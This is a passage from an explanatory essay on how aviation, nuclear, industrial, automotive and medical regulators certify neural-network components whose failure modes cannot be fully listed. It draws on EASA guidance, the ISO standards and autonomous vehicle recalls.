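which gives *v* = 8 metres per second, or 29 km/h. The car would have to drive at less than half of 60 km/h and stop for every cardboard box. The camera network is there to let the car go faster and ignore the boxes, so this guard gives up most of what the network was for. That may be acceptable for a slow vehicle in a warehouse. In the emergency braking system, where the driver chooses the speed, braking for every object would produce the very false alarms that the output limit is supposed to contain.

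### What a guard still has to know

Aravantinos and Schlicht describe three steps for designing a runtime safety mechanism: list the types of fault that could cause the unwanted failure, design a way to detect each one, and decide how the system should react. The engineer still needs a list, but it only has to cover wrong outputs, such as a missed pedestrian, a missed cyclist or a car mistaken for a pedestrian. It might also separate small errors in an object's direction from large ones, since the car can tolerate some error. The list depends on what the object detector is for, so it would be the same for a hand-written program.

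Engineers normally use such mechanisms against random hardware faults, whereas a network's failures are systematic. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that the approach still fits, because a network's answer may change if a pedestrian moves slightly, and engineers can no more predict this than they can predict which chip will fail next.

She also has to measure the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of faults that the mechanism detects. It was 90% for a pressure sensor that reads high, and it was missing from the camera network's row in the failure table. Aravantinos and Schlicht suggest measuring it by counting how many of the network's errors the monitor detects on a test set. KGFP's coverage on everyday photographs was two thirds or more. If the test set contains no wheelchair users at dusk, the monitor might catch all of the network's misses of them or none, and the coverage figure would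 be the same. The half-second cap on braking doesn't have this problem, because it never uses the image.

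## How aviation, nuclear and industrial safety authorities deal with the gap

The engineer has tested the camera network, proved what she could about it and added safeguards, but its failure table still has empty cells. In aviation or nuclear power, an authority would have to decide whether to allow such a system. These authorities want strong evidence before anyone uses a machine, and they ask how its parts can fail. So far they have dealt with the lack of a complete list of failure modes mainly by keeping networks out of jobs in which an unlisted failure could kill someone. Europe's aviation authority has also described in detail what other evidence an applicant could offer.

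### What aviation asks of ordinary equipment

An aircraft maker has to show that failures with worse effects are less likely. The limits run from about one per thousand flight hours for minor failures to about one per billion for catastrophic ones. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers check this by working out what each failure of each part would do on its own, which they can do only for failures they know about.

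The calculated failure probabilities cover hardware. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) that safety assessments don't quantify the reliability of software. The maker gives each program a development assurance level, from A if an error could be catastrophic to D if the effect would be minor, and follows a stricter development process at the higher levels. The assessment is based on the assumption that this process has made dangerous errors unlikely enough, and the maker designs the rest of the system to contain any that remain.

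Neither treatment suits a camera network, which doesn't wear out and has no detailed written requirements.

### Which jobs a network may do

EASA wrote the concept paper to show applicants what to expect until formal rules exist, so it is not binding. The agency will at first limit networks trained on labelled examples to assurance level C or below, and those trained on unlabelled data to level D. It says it set these limits because it has little operating experience with its guidance, and because nobody has yet worked out how an applicant could meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels.

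In conventional design, a maker can often assign a lower assurance level to each of two independent components that back each other up. EASA also does not allow this inside the part of the system that contains the network. The restriction seems sensible, since two networks can share most of their errors.

A separate scale describes how much authority the system has. At Level 1 it informs or advises a person, who makes the decision. At Level 2 it can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees and can override it. At Level 3 it has full authority, and a person supervises it remotely or not at all. The 2024 issue covers Levels 1 and 2.

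Suppose a network uses a camera on a small aircraft to point out other aircraft to the pilot. This is Level 1, and if the pilot still has to keep looking out of the window, a miss might count as minor. If the same network steered the aircraft away from traffic by itself, a miss could be catastrophic. Both systems could have identical weights and the same failures that nobody has listed, but for now EASA would accept only the first, because a miss would have less serious consequences.

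### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA proposes "learning assurance", an extension of development assurance, for the networks it accepts. The applicant has to show, with a level of confidence that suits the risk, that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The network must also meet its requirements, work on data that was not used to train it and keep working under disturbances.

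The applicant starts by defining the operating domain, first for the whole system, such as daytime flight in clear weather, and then in more detail for the part that contains the network. For the traffic camera, the details might include how many pixels the other aircraft fills and how bright the sky is behind it. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft third issue of the concept paper, EASA treats these descriptions as a proxy for traceability. Engineers can't trace a network's output to a written rule, but they can show that the output occurred within the declared conditions.

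The applicant next has to show that the training and test data are correct, complete and representative of the operating domain. "Complete" here means that the data cover the declared conditions, which is a weaker requirement than listing every failure mode.

EASA separates two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, and more data will not remove it. The other comes from missing knowledge, for instance because the training data left out part of the operating domain. EASA relies on learning assurance to deal with missing knowledge. That works if the team can tell what is missing, but the hardest failures to find involve gaps nobody knew about.

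Then the applicant has to show that the network generalises, meaning that it performs adequately on new inputs from the operating domain. Let *E*_in be its error on the data used in development and *E*_out its average error in operation. The difference between them is the generalisation gap:

*E*_out = *E*_in + gap

The team can't know *E*_out before the system enters service, so it calculates an upper limit for the gap from either the network's complexity or its results on data kept out of training. If the traffic network misses 1% of aircraft in the training images and the gap is at most 0.5 percentage points, the team has to allow for misses of up to 1.5% in its safety assessment. If the limit is too large to be useful, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the rest of the system.

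Robustness means that the network keeps working in all foreseeable conditions. The applicant also has to consider attackers, including those who use adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that produce a large error. EASA acknowledges that no known defence works in every case and warns that protection may become ineffective faster than it does for other aviation technology. It therefore wants the system to fail safely even under unforeseen kinds of attack, a requirement that applies more to the surrounding system than to the network.

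Monitoring continues after approval. Before the system enters service, the applicant decides which data to record, which measurements would reveal a problem, and what values would trigger action. Once it is in service, engineers look for near misses, declining performance and inputs that no longer match the original assumptions. The system also has to detect inputs outside its operating domain, which EASA notes can be fairly simple for a few measurements but much more complicated for images.

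### The failure list that EASA still wants

Even with learning assurance, EASA asks the applicant for a taxonomy of the ways in which the part containing the network can fail, with means of detecting each. The traffic camera's list might be short: it misses an aircraft, reports one that isn't there, puts one in the wrong place, or answers too late. An engineer can plausibly list all the kinds of wrong output that matter to the pilot without knowing which images cause them.

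Where the safety assessment needs numbers, the applicant has to estimate the probability of each failure mode from the network's measured performance and add a margin for the generalisation gap. The calculation then accounts for any program that processes the network's outputs, such as the one in Pai's sign detector, which needs 6 detections in 12 images. Finally, the applicant looks for regions of the operating domain where errors cluster, and either limits the system's use there or adds other protection.

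EASA asks for an estimate of a neural network's reliability, although nobody has to quantify the reliability of ordinary software. Because the estimate comes from testing, it includes failures that nobody has listed, provided that the test data resemble real use.

But the estimate is an average, as EASA acknowledges. If one traffic picture in 100,000 showed a white glider against snow, missing every such glider would raise the network's average miss rate by only 0.001 percentage points. A pilot who flies near an alpine gliding club in winter would face a much higher risk than the average suggests. EASA also concedes in a footnote that connecting probabilities in machine learning with safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation.

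The usefulness of the estimate depends on the assurance level. A team could directly test a limit of one minor failure per thousand hours. Testing the limit for catastrophic failures would take far too long, so the applicant would have to rely mostly on evidence that the team had worked carefully. EASA's exclusion of levels A and B is consistent with this statistical limit, though EASA doesn't give it as the reason.

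The agency also accepts that a team may not be able to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective for learning assurance and explanation. Other safety measures can then cover the remaining risk, but they can't make up for gaps in the safety assessment, which includes the list of failure modes.

### From guidance to rules

EASA is now turning the guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act, which covers many industries. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these general specifications to the regulations for each part of aviation.

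The draft third issue of the concept paper came seven months later. EASA (2026) says the draft adds Level 3 systems and more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

| | Concept paper, Issue 02 | NPA 2025-07 | Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2024 | 10 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
| Status | Guidance, not binding | Proposed specifications | Draft guidance; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
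| Learning from data | Labelled data, with first objectives for unlabelled data | Labelled and unlabelled data | Adds trial and error |
| Authority of the system | Levels 1 and 2 | Levels 1 and 2 | Adds Level 3 |

In its paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still called the third issue "proposed".

The proposed rules keep some firm limits. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, includes systems that could fail catastrophically in its list of exclusions. If that is the whole restriction on critical uses, it is looser than the one in the 2024 guidance, which also keeps networks out of level B, one step below catastrophic. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that certified systems may not keep learning during operation. The team has to retrain offline and introduce each new version through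 a documented change process, so the network in the aircraft is at least the one that the team tested.

The draft third issue may bring a larger change. According to mefby, a system shown to make operations safer overall could have its assurance level lowered by one. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case. There is a good argument for this, because refusing a traffic detector that spots many aircraft the pilot would have missed also leads to deaths. But a lower level requires less evidence about the detector's own failures, and a team has to know something about those failures to show that the benefit outweighs them.

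EASA also expected industry to supply some of the missing methods. In 2024 it was following the work of a joint group from two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States. The group's planned standard for machine learning in aircraft is ED-324/ARP6983. The MLEAP research project has worked on how to assess generalisation, data completeness and robustness, the steps of learning assurance for which applicants most need agreed methods.

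*EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reported that EASA's framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025. In September 2026, EASA said people were exploring AI assistance for aircrew, and its account of recent work listed guidance, proposed rules and research but no certified product. The head of training at the pilot school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035.

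### What pilots and developers object to

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI in aviation must meet the same standards as any other system. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach their decisions. By that standard, learning assurance would have to show how the network works, not only how it was trained.

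Applied strictly, this would rule out the traffic camera even as an extra aid to the pilot. That seems too strict for a device whose misses leave the pilot no worse off than before. But the pilot may come to depend on the camera and look out of the window less often. A miss would then no longer be minor, even though the network had not changed. EASA agrees that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether people can realistically do what is expected of them in both normal and abnormal conditions. An applicant who claims a low assurance level because the pilot is watching should have to show that pilots keep watching.

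*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) points out that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define the operating domain, although the whole method depends on that definition. Data coverage, generalisation and monitoring all refer back to it. If the definition leaves out gliders over snow, the data can count as complete and the system can pass its tests even though nobody has examined that case.

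EASA says that some of its objectives may not yet be achievable with current technology. Learning assurance currently combines a statistical estimate with a record of careful work. This makes unidentified failure modes less dangerous in low-risk functions, but it doesn't identify them.

### Nuclear regulators prefer simple technology

In their 2024 paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC explain that nuclear engineering standards call for technology to be as simple as possible, "with as few unknown failure types as possible", so that engineers can analyse its failures. Neural networks meet this standard poorly. The three regulators therefore warn that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system, and that some failures would have such serious consequences that an applicant would find it very hard to justify using AI.

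They sort possible uses by how much a failure would matter and how much the AI does without a person.

| | A person can check the output first | Little or no time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little effect on safety | Most flexibility | The operator must keep performance from degrading |
| Failure could seriously affect safety | Example: help with designing safety systems. Every output needs robust checking | Example: control and protection of the reactor. The AI must work, or a sturdier system must contain its failure |

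A use of AI can also be riskier than it looks. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI system analyzes maintenance records for a plant's turbines and recommends dropping some maintenance tasks. If the turbines then shut down unexpectedly more often, the reactor has to shut down more often too, which places extra demands on its protection system.

The paper recommends that an operator start from existing standards, identify where they don't fit AI, and find another way to manage the risk in each gap. It is not a requirement or formal guidance, and approval by one of the three regulators would not bind the others. The regulators did not expect agreed standards for AI in nuclear plants in the near future. They also said that experience with AI in nuclear safety was limited and that most of the activity was still research.

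### Integrity from the architecture

Since no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC conclude that it is difficult to trust one "with any level of integrity". The integrity may have to come from the architecture instead, meaning how the AI connects to the rest of the plant. If a conventional system limits the AI's outputs to a range of safe values, an unexpected failure may have no dangerous consequences. Several independent layers of protection serve the same purpose, because safety then doesn't depend on any single layer.

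They are also more sceptical of testing than EASA is, because they consider most AI systems too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of their safety. The two positions are compatible, because EASA combines its statistical estimates with other evidence and keeps networks out of the most critical functions.

A human operator is one possible layer of protection, but the regulators doubt that operators can always provide it. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of a conventional control system and notice when one misbehaves, but they can't do this with a neural network. They may also stop checking an AI that is usually right, which would make them an ineffective backup.

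With an output limit or a protective layer, the engineer needs to know much less about the network's failures. She may still need to know how often they occur. As an invented example, suppose a network adjusts the cooling of a reactor, and a conventional protection system shuts the reactor down if the temperature gets too high. The protection fails once in 10,000 demands. The frequency of accidents is then

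accidents per year = demands per year × 1/10,000

If the network causes one demand on the protection system a year, the plant can expect an accident about once in 10,000 years. If it causes one a week, the plant can expect an accident about once in 190 years. The protection system makes the network's failure rate measurable, although the accident rate still depends on it. Three years of representative operation without a demand are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the network causes less than one a year. Without the protection system, the engineer would have to demonstrate a rate of one failure in 10,000 years from the network's record alone, which would take 30,000 years of operation without a failure.

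The calculation also assumes that the network and the protection fail independently, but they may fail together if both rely on the same faulty temperature sensor. In 2021, ONR's advisers wanted evidence for the assumption.

The three regulators still want engineers to understand how the AI may fail. To limit the outputs, an engineer has to know which ones are dangerous, but she doesn't need a list of the situations that produce them. This approach relies largely on the system's architecture instead of a list of failures, and secondarily on evidence of careful development.

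The regulators also accept that some failures may be tolerable. One of their examples is a glove box, a sealed container in which workers handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. An AI-controlled machine could take over the work, and the reduction in workers' exposure to radiation may outweigh a negligible risk that the machine damages the container. In that case, the operator could justify using the AI without a complete account of how it could fail.

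### Industrial plants

Industrial safety systems fall under IEC 61508, the general standard from which the nuclear standard IEC 61513 derives. The allowance IEC 61508 makes for type B components doesn't cover a neural network's systematic failures, and Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI.

A plant can often use AI without challenging this. In Lundteigen's pressure vessel, the safety function consists of the transmitters, controller and valve that shut the process down. A network could adjust the pressure during normal production to save energy, while the shutdown system remained conventional. As in the nuclear example, the engineer would have to show that the network doesn't trigger the shutdown system too often and can't disable it. An assessor could judge the shutdown system by the existing rules, without a list of the situations in which the network chooses the wrong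 pressure.

That arrangement works because pressure is easy to measure without a network. It works less well when the safety function has to recognise something, as when a robot arm must stop for a person but not for a passing box. A conventional sensor can stop the arm for anything that comes close. If the factory's operators find that too disruptive and use a camera network to tell people from boxes, the network becomes part of the safety function, and the assessor must again deal with its unlisted failures.

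## How road vehicle and medical device regulation deals with the gap

Aviation and nuclear authorities can still keep neural networks out of the most dangerous jobs. Road and medical regulators are less able to do so, because cars on the road already use neural networks to process camera images and hospitals already use them to read scans. These regulators therefore accept that some failures will be discovered only in service, and they specify what manufacturers must do before and after a failure is discovered.

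### Known and unknown situations

ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults in cars, is based on the assumption that a system is safe as long as it works as intended. A neural network that processes camera images can break this assumption by missing a wheelchair user even when every chip and line of code is working properly. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers hazards like this, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It applies to systems that depend on sensing their surroundings, including emergency braking.

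The standard distinguishes a weakness in the system from the triggering condition, the circumstance that sets it off. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The weakness is poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made that sign look like a vehicle. ISO acknowledges that such weaknesses could be called systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies.

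An engineer sorts every relevant scenario into one of four areas. For the braking system, they might look like this:

| | The car copes | The car behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the team | An adult on a zebra crossing at noon | A child stepping out from behind a van into low sun |
| Unknown to the team | Someone carrying a kayak | A wheelchair user at dusk |

The team can deal with the child and the van by improving the camera or restricting when the system operates. It can't do this for the wheelchair user, so it searches for such cases, and each one it finds becomes a known hazard it can work on. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024), the standard then calls for statistical testing to show that the risk from the remaining unknown scenarios is low enough.

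The central aim of traditional safety engineering, according to the National Academies committee, is to "exhaustively identify all potential harms". ISO 21448 departs from this aim by letting a maker release a car while some dangerous scenarios are still unidentified, provided that they are rare or mild enough.

The number of scenarios in each area is a poor measure of the risk. Suppose the team knows of 200 dangerous scenarios that each occur once in 100 million kilometres. Together they occur twice per million kilometres. A single unknown dangerous scenario that occurs once in 100,000 kilometres would occur ten times per million kilometres, five times as often as all the known ones combined.

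### How much unknown risk is acceptable

The maker first chooses an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per *X* kilometres, based on traffic statistics. It then sets a validation target, such as *Y* hours of driving without dangerous behaviour, to show that the system meets the criterion. ISO does not specify *X* or *Y*. It defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which gives engineers no numerical limit.

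*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) lists the principles that the standard offers as examples. One requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as what it replaces, and another requires the risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. A system can meet one but not the other. For example, a braking system that halves pedestrian injuries compared with existing cars meets the first, but if adding a cheap radar would halve them again, the risk is not yet as low as reasonably practicable.

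The unknown scenarios are harder to quantify. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 gives no method for determining how many dangerous scenarios there are or how often they occur. The standard instead suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk. The recommended ones include exploring real traffic and long-term fleet tests, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes. A carmaker therefore still relies on the statistical methods described earlier, which require many test miles.

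Engineers can also underestimate a risk by treating related conditions as independent. Suppose it rains heavily during 2% of encounters with pedestrians, and 1% of pedestrians carry an open umbrella. If the network fails only on umbrellas in heavy rain, an engineer who multiplies the two figures expects failures in 0.02% of encounters. But people open umbrellas because it is raining, so the true figure could be close to 1%, or 50 times as high. Reichenbächer and colleagues read the standard as requiring engineers to account for this kind of dependence. Engineers therefore need to know how often conditions occur together, so the researchers want to collect that data from customers' cars.

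*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* explains that under ISO 21448, no known scenario may expose specific road users to unreasonable risk, even if the total risk is acceptable. A team that knows its network misses wheelchair users therefore can't excuse the failure with an acceptable total risk. Until the team discovers the failure, only the limit on total risk protects those users.

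The maker must also plan before release how it will monitor cars on the road. Useful records include the moments when a driver unexpectedly takes over. But when the braking system's network misses a person, there is little record of the mistake, because the network has logged an empty street and the driver may brake as usual. An engineer could save the images whenever the driver brakes hard and the network has reported nothing, but someone would then have to sort through many harmless cases, such as a driver braking for a turning he had almost missed.

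### The argument that the carmaker has to write

ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals specifically with AI and extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It also covers networks that don't sense the vehicle's surroundings, such as one that optimises an engine controller.

ISO says that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Instead, the carmaker has to write a safety argument for each project. The document describes what this argument can draw on, including a safety analysis of the training data and another that starts from test results. It also covers retraining and approving the retrained network, and calls for periodic reviews of the argument while the cars are in use.

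The team would have to think of counting wheelchairs in the camera network's data, but if it did, it might find that only a dozen images contain one. It could then set a minimum number of such images and measure the results for wheelchairs separately.

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, takes a similar approach for driverless vehicles. It requires a safety case but doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a road test. Much of it lists topics that the developer has to address or justify omitting, so that nobody overlooks, say, emergency vehicles. The lists can grow as people learn from incidents, and nobody claims they are complete.

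UL 4600 also calls for developers to attach measurements to the claims in the safety case and to keep taking them in service. For a claim that the car misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, the developer has to watch for signs that the real rate is higher. If a measurement contradicts a claim, part of the safety argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. This seems to be the standard's most useful idea for a component with failure modes that nobody has listed, though it works only for claims that somebody thought to measure.

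### Approval before sale, or recall afterwards

In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can sell them without prior federal approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) may test vehicles already on sale, investigate suspected defects and require a recall. For software, a recall often means an update that the cars download. States can add their own rules about where driverless cars may operate.

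Most other large car markets use type approval, in which an authority or a laboratory acting for it examines the design and a sample vehicle before the model goes on sale. This lets an assessor question the safety argument before sale, whereas under self-certification outsiders may first examine it after something has gone wrong. But type approval doesn't require a complete list of failures either, and an assessor who sees only a sample car and its paperwork may miss a scenario the maker missed.

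On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted international rules for driverless cars, with identical requirements under two treaties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 treaty accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition. The rules take effect in those countries only through their own regulations, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explained before the vote.

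| | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the rules | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
| Approval in one country counts in others | Yes | No |

Reports differ on when the rules will take effect. An official of the working party behind them told AFP that he expected them to enter into force in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they would do so about a month after adoption. The dates may differ because the two treaties have different procedures.

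The rules require a driverless car to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) calls this principle central. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, write a safety case and report on how the cars perform in service. The rules give these more weight than fixed pass-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. They also bar a car from relying on a system that modifies itself through real-time learning (Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*).

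The emergency braking system falls outside these rules because a human is driving. UN Regulation No. 152 covers it instead, and relies on track tests with target vehicles and dummy pedestrians. Those tests give a clear result, but only for a small set of scenes that every manufacturer knows in advance.

### Medical devices and the duty to foresee

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, the industry's general standard for risk management. They list the known and foreseeable hazards, estimate the harm from each, reduce the risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard allows for the possibility that the first list may be incomplete by requiring makers to collect reports from the field once the device is on sale and check them for hazards they hadn't recognised.

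In 2023 the American body AAMI and the British body BSI published a companion guide for machine learning, numbered 34971. It keeps this process and adds examples of what can go wrong, such as unrepresentative data and doctors who trust an output too readily. A team that read the guide before training the pneumothorax network would probably have checked the ages and sexes of its patients, but might not have thought of chest drains.

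The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI-enabled devices through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. For a network that marks fractures, the evidence might be its accuracy on a set of stored scans. Two networks with equal accuracy can still miss fractures in different patients, as the experiments with retrained copies showed, so equal average accuracy doesn't show that the new device has the same failures as the older one. The riskiest devices and those with no suitable predecessor go through other procedures.

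The FDA also lets makers submit planned changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them, what results they must reach and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This is a sensible way to handle retraining, which would otherwise need a new review each time or not happen at all.

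How much the plan protects patients depends on what it measures. The hip fracture network found 98% of fractures overall. Suppose its plan requires every retrained version to find at least 95%. If retraining lowered the detection rate for subtle fractures, which make up 6% of cases, from 90% to 70% and changed nothing else, the overall rate would drop by 1.2 points to 96.8%, and the new version would pass. A separate minimum for subtle fractures would stop it, but whoever writes the plan has to know about that subgroup at the time.

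European law has a similar limit. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks". A provider that searches competently can still comply if it misses a risk that no reasonable expert would have predicted. The provider must also evaluate further risks that emerge from monitoring after sale, so it cannot treat its list of risks as final.

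An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original Act put many medical devices in the second group and left cars mainly to type-approval law.

### What has gone wrong on the road

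If these systems rely on learning from service, it matters what service has taught and how many events it took.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her several seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict where she was going. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it calculated that a collision was imminent, it waited briefly before braking, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

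The misclassification alone need not have killed anyone, because a system that tracked an object moving into the vehicle's path could have braked without identifying it. People crossing in the middle of a road are also common enough that a list of cases could have included them.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software then wrongly identified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled over, dragging the woman several metres beneath it. Pulling over is a typical safe response, but here it caused additional injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company recalled its fleet to change the software. An analyst could have listed "person under the car after a collision" as a hazard, but only by examining the safe response as well as the driving.

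Waymo's cars have driven much further and have a longer record. By November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, once while a student was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo updated its software, but the district reported at least five violations after the update, and Waymo then issued a recall. A year later, NHTSA was investigating whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations in that investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

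On 4 April 2026, an empty Waymo car had to be pulled from high water in San Antonio. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that floodwater swept another into a creek on 20 April. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that on faster roads, the system could detect standing water and slow down but still drive into it.

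In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 had driven into closed freeway construction zones, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026)). The company kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix, but they were back by October, and eight drove into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo restricted where the cars could go, but three more incidents occurred three days later, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, Waymo stopped using freeways elsewhere in the country, and on 19 November it filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. None of the 11 incidents in October and November caused a collision.

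Waymo filed a second recall the same day. In May, one of its cars had correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and when they had gone, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle. The system had recognised the signal but hadn't kept following it once the officer was out of sight.

| Failure | Could a list have contained it? | Reported events before the response | What failed |
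|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Yes, people often cross away from crossings | 1 death | Classification, tracking and the delay before braking |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes, though it needs a second look at the safe response | 1 serious injury | Identification of the impact, then the decision to pull over |
| Waymo, school buses | Yes, stopping is the law | 19 listed by one school district | Not clear from the reports |
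| Waymo, floods | Yes | 2 in San Antonio | The response to water already detected |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Yes | At least 13, then 11 more | Recognising or respecting the closure |
| Waymo, police officer | In general yes, but perhaps not with the officer hidden | 1 collision | Remembering the signal |

The reports don't include the companies' own hazard lists, so the second column is a judgement about what an analyst could have written down. They also seldom identify which parts of the software were trained networks. Still, nearly every situation in the table appears in a driving manual. An entry such as "obeys police officers" would have been true of the Waymo car when it stopped at the line but false half a minute later. The entry lacked the detail about passing traffic, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding details.

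The record is biased towards failures that people already have a name for, such as a school district's complaint that a car passed its buses. If a car brakes oddly for reasons that nobody can describe, witnesses may not report it, and an engineer may not connect it with a similar event in another city.

Medical failures are harder to notice than crashes. A patient with a missed fracture may return weeks later to a different hospital. Recalls give some evidence of these failures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a study of FDA-authorised devices, found that many recalls came within a year of authorisation and that the most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. That category can include ordinary software errors and faulty sensors as well as a network's mistakes. The study also can't count failures that nobody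 traced to a device, and those would probably include failures caused by an unlisted weakness on a small group of patients.

### Safer than a human on average

Waymo's defenders can accept the whole list of recalls and still argue that the cars should stay on the road. According to BGR, the company claimed in late 2025 that its cars had 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries. It claimed a 92% reduction for crashes involving pedestrians. By that figure, Waymo's cars would injure about 8 pedestrians over a distance in which human drivers would injure 100, so a regulator who kept the cars off the road until somebody could produce a complete list of their failures would be allowing about 92 more injuries.

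There is no complete list of the ways human drivers fail, either. They fall asleep, look at their phones and drive into floods. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said its car had slowed from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before the impact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child harder. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board have opened investigations, which may change that comparison.

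This is a strong argument, and the crash figures are too large to dismiss as luck. However, they are the company's own, and they depend on choosing human drivers who face similar roads and estimating how many minor crashes those drivers never report. They also cover several versions of the software, and a new version may have new faults. They provide much less evidence about deaths, since human drivers would have caused only about two over the distance Waymo had driven by the end of 2025.

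An average can also hide a group that is worse off. Suppose wheelchair users account for one in 1,000 of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure, and a robotaxi is ten times as dangerous to them as a human driver but 92% safer for everyone else. Its overall injury rate relative to human drivers is 0.999 × 0.08 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.09, so the headline safety improvement falls only from 92% to 91%. Wheelchair users could reasonably object to bearing extra risk while other people get the benefit, particularly if nobody told them. ISO 21448's rule about specific road users supports their objection, but somebody has to notice the higher risk before the rule can help them.

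Robotaxis that run the same software also share its flaws. When a human driver misreads a closed lane, the driver behind may read it correctly, but these robotaxis may all make the same mistake. If something changes across a city at once, many can fail at the same time. Waymo's cars drew criticism for their performance during power outages in San Francisco in December 2025, according to WSOC-TV. A few injuries a month across a country are a different kind of risk from hundreds in one evening, even if the yearly totals are equal. Past crash rates can't rule out hundreds of injuries in one evening if the event that would cause them hasn't happened yet.

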